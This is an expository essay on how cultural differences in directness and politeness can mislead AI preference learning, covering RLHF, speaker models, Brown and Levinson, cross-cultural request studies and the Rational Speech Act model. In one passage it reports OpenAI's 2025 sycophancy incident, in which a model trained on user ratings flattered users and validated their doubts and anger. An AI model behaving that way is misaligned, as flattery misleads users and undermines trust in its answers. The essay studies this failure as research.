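# Cultural differences in communication as a source of error in AI preference learning

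## How a system infers what a person wants

AI systems that serve people have to work out what those people want, but people rarely spell it out. The evidence consists of requests, ratings, choices between two replies, demonstrations of a task and remarks along the way. Preference inference is the use of this evidence to work out what a person wants from a reply or an action. Every such inference assumes something about how people express themselves, which differs between communities. A community here is any group that shares habits of expression, whether or not it coincides with a country or a language. A system that has learned one community's habits can therefore misread members of another.

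Human listeners make the same mistake. In April 1951, during the Korean War, 650 British soldiers of the Gloucestershire Regiment were defending a crossing on the Imjin River against a Chinese division of 10,000. After two days of fighting, as the defenders were gradually being cut off, the American general Robert Soule asked the British brigadier Thomas Brodie how the soldiers were doing. By the usual account, Brodie answered that things were "pretty sticky down there". This was British understatement for desperate trouble, but Soule took it to mean some difficulty and ordered the men to stand fast.

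The misunderstanding came only from how Brodie expressed what he wanted. He presumably wanted help for his men, or permission to withdraw them, and nothing in the story suggests that Soule would have refused a unit he knew to be close to destruction.

Examples of cultural differences in communication are easy to find, though the evidence for them is often weak. In a light-hearted 2019 poll based on an internet meme, YouGov asked Britons and Americans what some British phrases mean. The poll found that 68% of Britons took "With the greatest respect" as an insult, compared with 40% of Americans. It offered ready-made translations and asked how people interpret a phrase when they hear it, not what they mean when they use it. Britons also disagreed with one another about "I hear what you say", which 48% took as disagreement and 45% as agreement, so nationality is at best a rough guide to how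 someone talks.

### The signals, and what training does with them

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) fits the different kinds of evidence into one scheme by treating whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. The person tends to pick the option that better serves what they want. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the ways the person could have done the task. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. Even a row of shoes at the front door is evidence, because somebody made the effort to line them up. The paper is about robots, but the scheme also applies to chatbots.

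Unless a person is comparing options they were given, the system usually has to assume what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inference worse. This matters a good deal when the system interprets speech. Suppose a user would never say a flat "no" to an offer of help. If the system assumes that the user could have said "no" but chose "maybe later" instead, it will conclude that the user is still interested.

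Chatbots learn from several of these signals in turn. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, which does not by itself make it do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model called InstructGPT to do so. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as annotators and began with instruction tuning, in which the annotators wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts and the model learned to imitate them.

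Annotators then ranked alternative replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score, which is higher for replies that annotators would probably prefer. Its formula assumes that the wider the gap in score between two replies, the more reliably people choose the higher-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to favour the kind of reply that scores highly. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgements.

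Annotators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves, on prompts that were mostly in English. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so an annotator ranking the replies had to guess what a stranger had wanted. The annotator's own way of reading requests therefore affects the data before any reward model is trained on it.

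Ratings also need interpretation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process with the same basic structure but more reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users, among other changes. The resulting model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The training had treated a thumbs-up as a sign that an answer was good, when it meant that the user liked it.

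Finally, a system can learn from what users say next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer, and complains. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each piece of its reply before and after it sees the complaint. Training then encourages the pieces that became more probable and discourages those that became less so. This depends on the model understanding the follow-up, which is easy with a blunt complaint and harder with a polite one. Results from this kind of signal have also been uneven. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of feedback from two collections of real conversations improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

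### Grice, and the need for a speaker model

The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) did much to explain why a polite complaint is hard to interpret. He pointed out that listeners routinely understand more than a speaker literally says. Someone who hears "Could you close the door?" closes the door instead of answering "yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) repeats an example in which a driver mentions being low on petrol and a companion replies that there is a station around the corner. The companion has not said that the station is open, but the remark would be pointless if it were shut, so the driver infers that the companion believes it is open. Grice called such an unspoken message an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it's open".

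Paul Grice argued that conversation is a joint enterprise. Under his Cooperative Principle, each person contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The more specific maxims are to say as much as the other person needs and no more, to say only what one has grounds to believe, to be relevant, and to be clear. A listener who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can work out what the speaker must have meant.

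The maxims leave a lot open, and custom settles some of it. "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do, although the word "some" does not mean that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes a view that such habits are pragmatic conventions. On this view, they are arbitrary because a different practice could have served the same purpose, and new speakers pick them up from earlier ones, often without instruction. If so, there is no reason to expect every community to have the same conventions, or its members to be able to list their own. Speakers also have aims besides passing on information, such as protecting face, the public self-image that people use polite speech to preserve.

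The listener therefore needs some idea of how this speaker, or speakers like this one, would express a given wish. In an AI system, this is the speaker model, the system's assumption about how likely a person is to say or do something, given what they want. Jeon and colleagues write it as an equation in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with how well the choice serves the person. In a chatbot, the speaker model is mostly implicit and comes from the text and feedback the chatbot has learned from.

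Designers occasionally write down how a system should interpret a user's reaction. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that learns from users' reactions, in which a language model first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Its instructions exclude hedging, settling, silence, and thanks for the effort rather than the result. This cautious rule will prevent some bad guesses, but a user who hedges every criticism out of politeness will teach the system very little.

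### A draft that is "perhaps a little long"

Bayes' rule shows how much the inferred wish can depend on the speaker model. For each possible wish, the rule multiplies its probability before the person spoke by the speaker model's estimate of how likely this person would be to use these words if they had that wish. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the probability of each wish given the words.

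Suppose an assistant has written a draft and the user replies that it is "perhaps a little long". The user wants either a major cut or a minor one, and beforehand the two are equally likely. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. A direct speaker who wanted a major cut would probably say so, and would use this mild phrase with a probability of only 0.1. Wanting a minor cut, the same speaker would use it with a probability of 0.5. The chance that a direct speaker wants a major cut is then

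(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%.

An indirect speaker uses the phrase with a probability of 0.6 when wanting a major cut and 0.4 when wanting a minor one. For this speaker the chance of a major cut is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%.

Direct and indirect speakers use the same words, and the prior odds of what they want are also the same. An assistant built around direct speakers will trim a sentence or two for everybody, and it will be wrong six times in ten when an indirect speaker uses the phrase. The correct speaker model would lower that error rate only to four in ten, because the phrase is ambiguous even to a listener who knows the convention.

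A mismatch between the speaker model and the person's actual behavior is called misspecification. Researchers turned to learning from people because objectives for machines are so hard to write by hand. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) caution that this may only replace that problem with the at least equally hard one of specifying a model of the human.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that one can construct small biases in behaviour that produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred preference. It also identifies conditions, which Hong and colleagues consider reasonable, under which the error grows no faster than in proportion to the error in the human model. This second result is more encouraging, because it means that better models of people lead to more accurate inferences. But Hong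 and colleagues checked their theory on control tasks, and whether differences in politeness satisfy their conditions is an open question. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), theoretical work by Skalse and Abate found that a model of people as perfect optimisers is not robust to any misspecification, whereas one that allows for noisy choices is robust to quite a range.

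Predicting people's behaviour well is not enough either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. In the draft example, suppose that only users who want a major cut ever say "halve it". A model can score well by predicting exactly how often they say it, but that accuracy doesn't help it infer what they want, because anyone who says "halve it" wants a major cut, however common the remark is. Inference depends on how likely users who want different things are to use the ambiguous phrase, and a model can get those likelihoods wrong while predicting everything else correctly.

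### Different wants, or different words

When two communities give different feedback, they may differ in what they want, in how they express it, or in both.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot that learns from customers who want different things. Most are well off and would rather read about other things than a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, and poorer students lose information they need. Income here is hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's feedback but is not given to the reward model. The annotator's community is also hidden context, and it can affect feedback through what people want, how they express it, or both.

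When people give conflicting feedback, the remedy depends on whether they want different things or express the same preference differently. If they want different things, understanding them better will not produce one reply that suits them all, so somebody has to decide whose preference prevails or give each group its own reply. If they want the same thing, a better speaker model could serve everyone. If they differ both in what they want and in how they express it, correcting the speaker model still leaves a real disagreement to settle. We cannot tell from disagreement in the data which case applies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers, which are compatible with any of the three.

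An analyst can even mistake a difference in wording for a difference in wants. In the invented figures above, indirect speakers call a draft "perhaps a little long" half of the time, and half of them want a major cut. Suppose the analyst applies the direct speaker model to this community. Under that model, the phrase can appear half of the time only if every user wants a minor cut. The analyst would calculate correctly and still conclude that nobody in the community wants a major cut.

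Users often don't complain about such a mistake, so complaints can't be relied on to correct it. The assistant has returned a sensible, slightly shorter draft, which doesn't look like a malfunction. The user may finish the job alone or give up. A person who softened the first criticism may also soften the second, or keep it to themselves.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to classify 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% were plainly visible. One of the most common types was what Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but its reply is plausible enough that neither the user nor the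 assistant remarks on it. These mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, while visible failures were most associated with software development, where users can check the result and tend to object.

The headline figure is high partly because most users in the collection wrote only one message. In longer exchanges, the invisible share falls to 50%. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to newer models such as GPT-5.4, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, although most of the remaining failures were invisible. Replies that went ahead without asking what the user meant declined less sharply, from 39.5% of the original replies to 21.7% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the classifiers.

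None of these figures measures cultural misreading specifically, because Potts and Sudhof did not compare communities. Their method may also undercount such misreadings, because the classifying models had only the transcript and would not have counted a misreading that they also judged reasonable.

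## How directness and politeness differ between communities

The direct and indirect speakers in the draft example were invented, but linguists have spent about fifty years studying whether real communities differ in the same way. They still disagree about how deep the differences go. Most of their evidence is about requests, because people make requests frequently and often feel awkward making them.

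### Face and the weight of a request

Much of this research either applies or criticizes a theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson first published in 1978. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) draws on detailed studies of three unrelated languages: Tamil in southern India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and the English of England and the United States. Brown and Levinson found that speakers of all three form polite sentences in very similar ways, and proposed that a single motive explains the similarity.

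In Brown and Levinson's theory, speakers are polite in order to protect face, an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divided into two wants. Positive face is the want to be approved of, and negative face is the want to act without interference. A criticism threatens the listener's positive face, while a request threatens their negative face because it presses them to do something. Grice's maxims would favour a short, clear sentence in either case. When a speaker says something longer or vaguer, the listener looks for a reason, and on this theory the reason is often to protect face.

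Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates a speaker's options with different ways of asking someone to wash the dishes. The most direct is "Wash the dishes". Positive politeness appeals to closeness, as in "How about washing the dishes for us?", while negative politeness respects the listener's freedom, as in "Could you do the dishes?" Brown and Levinson considered a hint such as "I wonder if we have any clean dishes" safer still, because the speaker can always deny having asked for anything, though the safest option is not to ask at all.

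To predict which option a speaker will choose, Brown and Levinson add up three quantities:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat to face, D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act counts as in that culture. Speakers word the act more cautiously as W increases.

Communities can differ in all three terms, but R gives the clearest examples. Among friends in Uruguay, a person may say "I'll take one of your cigarettes". A British smoker is more likely to first ask whether the friend has any. Maria Sifianou observed that Greeks do not regard requests within their own circle as impositions, because they see helping as a duty. A Greek speaker's blunt request to a friend therefore does not signal impatience.

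The formula also shows why softening is hard to interpret. If each quantity runs from 1 to 5, a tiny favour (R = 1) asked of a remote superior (D = 4, P = 4) weighs 9, and so does an enormous favour (R = 5) asked of an acquaintance of equal rank (D = 3, P = 1). The theory predicts equally cautious wording for both. A listener cannot tell how large the speaker thinks the favour is without knowing how the speaker sees the relationship, and a chatbot would likewise need information about how the user sees the chatbot.

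### Politeness that nobody chooses

Brown and Levinson treat politeness as a tactic that the speaker chooses after weighing the threat. Scholars of Japanese objected that much politeness involves no such decision. Dimitrova-Galaczi reports Yoshiko Matsumoto's example of the sentence "Today is Saturday". A Japanese speaker who says this is asking nothing of anybody, but still has to choose an ending such as *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, and each implies a different relationship with the listener. Sachiko Ide calls this kind of politeness *wakimae*, or discernment. Speakers recognise everyone's place and use the forms that go with it, whatever they want at the time.

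If Ide is right, a system that treats everything a person does as a choice, as Jeon and colleagues propose, can easily misread honorifics. A formal ending that custom requires reflects the speaker's relationship with the listener and conveys very little about the request. It is no evidence that the speaker is hesitant or thinks the favour is large.

Yueguo Gu argued that politeness in Chinese is more a social norm than an instrument. A Chinese guest may refuse a second helping several times while wanting it, so the first "no" is poor evidence of what the guest wants. Persian similarly has an elaborate code of ritual offers and refusals, known as taarof. Onuigbo Nwoye, writing about the Igbo language of Nigeria, argued that face can belong to a group as well as an individual, and that Igbo speakers regard very few acts as impositions.

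Anna Wierzbicka complained that theorists had mistaken English habits for universal ones. In Polish, she pointed out, "Can you pass the salt?" sounds like a literal question, which is strange because the listener obviously can pass it.

Several of these critics partly accept the theory. Ide acknowledges that Japanese speakers also use politeness tactically, and de Kadt found both tactical and socially required politeness in Zulu. Gabriele Kasper added that all languages have some forms that mark social position, such as terms of address, but differ in how far they oblige speakers to use them. Richard Janney and Horst Arndt defend universals by arguing that they are necessarily abstract. People everywhere may want to protect face and still disagree about what damages it. But the claim that everyone shares this want is hard to disprove if the want can take any local form. It is also of little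 use to a listener who needs to know what a particular speaker means by a particular phrase.

### Counting direct requests

The debate lacked comparable data, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper set out to collect in the 1980s through the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project. Indiana University's guide to requests lists speakers from the United States, Australia, England, Canada, Denmark, Germany and Israel. The published comparisons also include Argentinian Spanish.

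The project used a discourse-completion test, in which people read a short description of a situation and fill in the missing line of a dialogue. In one situation, a student needs to cook but a flatmate has left the kitchen in a mess. The researchers separated the core of each request from additions such as a name, an excuse or an apology, then sorted the cores by directness. "Clean up the kitchen" is direct. "Could you clean up the kitchen?" is conventionally indirect, since people recognise the question as a request. "The kitchen is in a terrible mess" is a hint.

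Australians made less direct requests than speakers of American English, Canadian French, Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish. According to CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a summary by a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, 90% of the Australian requests were conventionally indirect or hints. Australians also used more softeners, such as "possibly" and "I was wondering", than the speakers of French, Hebrew and Spanish. A blog post, *request strategies across languages* (2013), reports that over half of the requests in Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish were also conventionally indirect.

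The communities therefore shared a favourite strategy but differed in how often they departed from it, and that difference can mislead a listener. Australians hear direct requests so rarely that one may sound angry or urgent to them, though an Israeli speaker might intend neither. House gives the example of a German shop assistant who directs a customer to the right aisle by saying "Go over there". An English-speaking customer may find this rude, although the assistant is only being helpful. CARLA warns against concluding that Australians are more polite than everybody else.

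Later work complicates the contrast between direct and indirect languages. Ogiermann (2009), in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, compared English, German, Polish and Russian requests in a situation taken from many earlier studies. Linguists had described direct requests as central to Polish and Russian, but in this situation speakers of all four languages mostly used conventionally indirect requests. They differed more in the words and grammar they used to soften the request. Wierzbicka's example of the salt may be right, but it doesn't show that Poles avoid asking for things with questions.

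A written questionnaire has weaknesses as a record of speech. People write what they think they would say, with time to consider it and no listener to offend. Having to fill in a blank also pushes them to say something. When Kenneth Rose and Reiko Ono also gave Japanese participants a multiple-choice version, the participants hinted or kept quiet more often than when they had to fill in the blank. Fill-in-the-blank questionnaires may therefore hide the reticence that researchers hoped to measure.

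Role-play is closer to conversation than a questionnaire is, because the other person replies. Márquez Reiter (2000), in *A contrastive study of requests and apologies*, had men and women act out the same situations in British English and Uruguayan Spanish, and again found differences in directness, so the questionnaire probably didn't create all such differences. However, people in a role-play, like people filling in a questionnaire, don't face the consequences of being rude.

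### Indirect without being polite

Brown and Levinson's ranking implies that a hint should be the most polite way to ask. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Blum-Kulka tested this by having Hebrew and English speakers judge requests for politeness and directness. They considered hints less polite than conventional requests such as "could you". She suggested that making a listener puzzle out what the speaker wants imposes on them in a different way, so clarity may itself be part of politeness. Brown and Levinson answered that this might hold only where people place a high value on a superior's time. Blum-Kulka left open whether the principle is universal.

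Conventional requests can also be ambiguous. In a related experiment that Blum-Kulka describes, about half of the participants said "can you open the window" could be either a question or a request. With "please" added, they all took it as a request. This happened in both English and Hebrew.

In some communities, directness may even be more polite than indirectness. The anthropologist Judith Irvine learned that among Wolof speakers in Senegal, a direct request was more polite than one hedged with remarks about the speaker's wishes or circumstances. A system that treats more hedging as more polite would rank these speakers' requests in the wrong order.

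Elinor Ochs Keenan's *The Universality of Conversational Postulates* (1976) raised a similar difficulty for Grice. It described a Malagasy-speaking village in Madagascar where people regularly gave less information than a listener needed. Someone who knew exactly where their mother was might answer that she was either in the house or at the market. An English speaker would infer that the person didn't know, but the villagers didn't infer this because they did not expect to be told everything. News was scarce and having it brought some prestige, and people were wary of committing themselves to a claim that might get somebody into trouble.

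Keenan allowed that Malagasy speakers sometimes try to be informative. Women withheld information less than men, and everybody was more forthcoming about trivial matters. A follower of Grice can reasonably reply that the maxim of informativeness exists in the village but other concerns often override it. Even so, a listener has to know how often that happens before drawing conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Keenan's evidence came from living in one community and observing it, so it shows that the English inference can fail, but not how widely.

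### High and low context

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall proposed a broader way to sort communities in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In high-context communication, people share so much background that they can leave most of the message unsaid, while in low-context communication they have to put it into words. Writers on business and technology often cite this distinction, usually with Japan as the high-context example and the United States as the low-context one.

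Some evidence fits Hall's description of high-context cultures. In a 1998 survey by Donghoon Kim, Yigang Pan and Heung Soo Park, the answers of Chinese and Korean participants were closer to that description than those of Americans. For *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails in their own language to an imagined boss, asking for a favour, disagreeing with a decision or refusing a task. The Japanese emails contained significantly more expressions per 100 words that signalled indirectness or softened an imposition.

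The experiment is good evidence that the Japanese employees softened their emails more, but much weaker evidence for Hall's account of high-context communication. The difference came mainly from polite request forms, apologies and intensifiers such as "sincerely", none of which leaves anything unsaid. One draft used as a model of high-context style apologises five times but also states the request in full ("I am writing to request three days of leave"). Sakai and colleagues found indirectness and softening too hard to separate, so they combined them in a single score. They also translated the Japanese emails into English before one bilingual coder counted the expressions, and the translation may have changed some of those expressions.

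Hall's critics make the more basic objection that countries' positions on his scale rest on weak evidence. Peter Cardon's *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model* (2008) reviewed the literature on business and technical communication, where Hall's theory of culture was among the most cited, and found little empirical support for it. Hall had not explained how he placed countries on the scale. *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?* (2011), by Markus Kittler, David Rygl and Alex Mackinnon, similarly found that many studies had relied on country classifications with inadequate evidence behind them. Hall's idea is still a useful reminder that listeners need background knowledge, but a system cannot use a country's label to estimate how likely a speaker there is to hint.

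### What people do on camera

Recordings of daily life avoid the problem of asking people how they would speak, and they also make communities look more alike. In *Universals and Cultural Diversity in the Expression of Gratitude* (2018), Simeon Floyd, Giovanni Rossi and colleagues examined about a thousand occasions when one person got help from another, in recordings of eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Cha'palaa in Ecuador, Siwu in Ghana and Murrinhpatha in Australia. People said thank you, or something similar, only about one time in twenty. English and Italian speakers did so more often, about one time in seven, while the Cha'palaa speakers never did.

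Even English speakers usually accepted help without saying thank you. Someone who is passed the salt usually just uses it, so not thanking the helper doesn't necessarily mean they are ungrateful. If a system counts thanks as approval, its designers should therefore be careful about what they infer from silence.

*Shared Cross-Cultural Principles Underlie Human Prosocial Behavior at the Smallest Scale* (Rossi et al., 2023) draws on recordings from the same range of communities. Someone signalled a need for help about once every two minutes, and others complied roughly seven times as often as they refused. People who refused usually gave a reason, while those who complied rarely did. These patterns held in all the communities, despite large differences in how they live.

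The recordings are compatible with the studies of requests. They mostly show relatives, friends and neighbours asking one another for small things. Distance, power and imposition are all low in these situations, so Brown and Levinson would expect anybody to ask with little ceremony. The findings I have described also concern whether people helped and gave thanks, not how they phrased requests. Still, the recordings suggest that cultural differences are smallest in ordinary cooperation that takes little effort, and that researchers who study awkward favours and refusals have been studying the situations where the differences are largest.

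### Polite words in four languages

In *TYDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected politeness ratings for 500 examples in each of nine languages. Multilingual models recognised politeness fairly well in languages for which they had received no politeness training, though significantly less accurately than people. Some politeness cues must therefore carry over from one language to another.

In *Comparing Styles across Languages*, Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) studied which cues signal politeness or rudeness in different languages. They collected 22,800 short passages from discussions among Wikipedia editors, 5,700 each in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Three native speakers rated each passage on a five-point scale from rude (−2) to polite (2). The researchers trained a model for each language to predict the ratings. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide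 a model's prediction among the words that contributed to it, and averaged these values over categories of words.

Thanks and apologies made a passage more polite in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. "Please" did so strongly in Japanese but not in the other three, where it often accompanied a reprimand, as in "please read the archives". Words such as "mate" and "bro" suggested politeness in Japanese and rudeness in English and Chinese. Yes-or-no questions tended to be polite only in English. Phrases like "by the way", which the researchers counted as indirectness, seemed polite in English and Japanese and rude in Spanish and Chinese. "Could you" and "can you" did not clearly differ in politeness, although textbooks often recommend "could you" as more polite.

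In one example, an English passage thanks another editor and asks them to "stop editing as soon as possible". The English model classified it as polite, but the Chinese model classified a direct translation as rude. A bilingual speaker agreed that the instruction sounds more aggressive in Chinese. An assistant that translates a user's words faithfully can therefore change how harsh the user sounds.

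These results describe how readers react, which may differ from what the writers wanted. Havaldar and colleagues also caution that Wikipedia discussions resemble talk at work more than talk among friends. The native speakers often disagreed with one another, with agreement averaging 0.186 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings averaged 0.33 for Japanese passages and between −0.12 and 0.05 for the other languages, but the standard deviation within each language was at least 0.80. The largest gap between two languages was therefore only a little over half the typical spread within one.

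### Differences within a country

Part of that spread comes from grouping people by language. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that Spaniards and Mexicans probably express politeness differently, and British and American listeners can disagree about how much praise "quite good" conveys. Communication styles also vary within countries. The linguist Deborah Tannen recorded a Thanksgiving dinner in California at which the New Yorkers talked fast and over one another to show interest. The Californians took this for interruption and tended to stop talking.

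Class can affect directness as much as region does, even among English speakers who live a few miles apart. In *Ways with Words* (1983), Shirley Brice Heath described schools in the Carolinas where teachers gave orders in the form of questions, such as "Is this where the scissors belong?" Children from a nearby Black working-class community were used to direct orders and often did not recognise the question as an order. The teachers could easily mistake this for disobedience.

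People also speak differently depending on who they are with. "Bro" can be affectionate to a close friend and insulting to a stranger, and Havaldar and colleagues note that age and gender affect how polite people seem. Hofweber studied business emails by people who used English as a common language and found that requests were generally direct, and that senior employees were more direct than junior ones. The size of that difference depended on the writer's gender and linguistic background, so neither rank nor nationality was enough to predict how direct a request would be.

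AI writing tools can also change how directly people write. Sakai and colleagues gave their participants AI drafts to edit. Japanese employees who received a low-context draft used 3.7 fewer indirect or softening expressions per 100 words than in the email they had written alone, and Americans who received a high-context draft used 4.9 more. Drafts closer to the writers' own habits changed their style much less, as expected, since there was less to change. In every group, an average of more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. An assistant that used such an email to learn how its sender expresses a wish would mostly learn another model's style.

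## How a listener decodes polite words

The calculation for "perhaps a little long" used invented figures for how likely each kind of speaker was to use the phrase. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, derives such figures from what words mean and what speakers are trying to achieve. Researchers can fit the model to people's answers to examine whether two communities differ in the meanings they give words, in their aims as speakers, or in both.

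### Listeners who think about speakers

The model has three layers. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains them with a small game. The game has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The bottom level is a literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. This listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a 50% chance each after hearing "blue", and is certain of the blue circle after hearing "circle".

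The model then adds a speaker who chooses words by how likely they are to lead the literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so the speaker says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so the speaker says each with probability 1/2.

The pragmatic listener, at the top level, hears "blue" and uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker means. If both blue objects were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the speaker means the square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", even though "blue" is equally true of both. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature, and the model gives it a probability.

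In symbols, s is what the speaker has in mind and u is what the speaker says:

Literal listener: L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × (1 if u is true of s, otherwise 0)

Speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (ln L0(s | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". P(s) is how likely s was before anyone spoke, C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best words. In the game, α is 1 and every word takes equal effort. If α is 2, the speaker says "circle" four times in five when they mean the blue circle, and the pragmatic listener's 60% rises to 71%. A listener who thinks the speaker chooses words carefully therefore reads more into the same word.

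People outside Western communities also draw inferences of this general kind. *Ad hoc pragmatic implicatures among Shipibo-Konibo children* reports that children aged 8 to 10 in the Peruvian Amazon drew them successfully, but younger children did not. Children in the United States and Europe tend to start at about four.

### Kindness and honesty

The basic speaker only wants to be understood with little effort. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, added other aims. In their example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann privately thinks it deserves between zero and three hearts. She can say that it was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing, and she tends to choose the words with the highest utility:

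utility = a × information + b × kindness + c × self-presentation − effort

Information is the logarithm of the probability Bob would assign to Ann's real opinion after hearing her. It is zero if he would be certain of that opinion and falls as he assigns it less probability. Kindness is the average value of the ratings Bob would infer, so "amazing" scores well whatever Ann thinks. Self-presentation is the logarithm of the probability Bob would assign to the mixture of honesty and kindness that Ann wants him to see in her. Effort depends on the number of words, so "wasn't terrible" takes more than "bad". The weights a, b and c set how much each aim matters to Ann.

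An invented example with only two aims, information and kindness, shows how a speaker's weights change what a listener should conclude from a compliment. A poem is equally likely to be good, which is worth 1 to the poet, or bad, which is worth 0. A literal listener who hears either word is 90% confident that it is true, and α is 1. If the speaker cares only about information, a pragmatic listener who hears "good" should also be 90% confident that the poem is good. If the speaker weighs the two aims equally, the listener should be only 71% confident, because such a speaker calls a bad poem good about a third of the time. If the speaker cares only about kindness, "good" carries no information and the listener should stay at 50%. An assistant that assumes its users care only about information will overrate its own work if they give kindness equal weight.

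Yoon and colleagues tested the full model on 202 people in the United States, who read 12 scenarios each and chose what Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, kind, or both. When Ann wanted to be both and the performance was bad, participants favoured phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". The fitted weight on kindness was 0.02 when the goal was to inform and 0.31 when it was to be kind. Self-presentation had the largest weight under all three goals.

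The full model made the participants' answers at least 50,000 times more probable than the next best model did. That model left out the goal of being kind for its own sake. Removing the goal of self-presentation or of conveying information hurt the fit more.

All the participants were in one country, but Yoon and colleagues suggest that cultures may weight the aims differently, and that listeners' expectations of honesty and the value people place on a given verdict could also vary. *Modeling social influences on indirectness in a Rational Speech Act approach* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2022) extends an earlier version of the model by linking the weights to the relationship between speaker and hearer, much as Brown and Levinson's formula takes account of distance and power.

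Ide's objection that much politeness is custom also applies to this kind of model. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes an artificial-language experiment in which speakers favoured the form that brought more success but still drifted towards forms they had recently seen others use. A model based only on speakers' aims would not predict that drift. Large language models given the same task relied almost entirely on their instructions.

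### British and American readers

In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) used the approach to compare two communities that share a language. They combined five modifiers ("slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely") with seven descriptions ("exhausted", "boring", "difficult", "concerned", "understandable", "impressive" and "helpful").

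In the first experiment, 23 British and 26 American participants read short scenes. In one, Amy thanks her friend Lisa for some baking tips and says "You've been very helpful". Participants marked on a slider how helpful Amy had found the tips. Each person rated all 35 combinations and 35 versions without a modifier. Machino and colleagues rescaled the ratings by each person's average and spread, so that a habit of marking the ends of the slider would not look like a difference in meaning.

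British participants read "quite" as weaker than Americans did, by 0.28 standard deviations, and "very" as stronger by the same amount. The other three modifiers showed no reliable difference, and both groups ranked all five in the same order of strength. The overall evidence that the countries differed is fairly good (p = 0.006). The evidence for "quite" (p = 0.023) and "very" (p = 0.032) individually is weaker, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five words.

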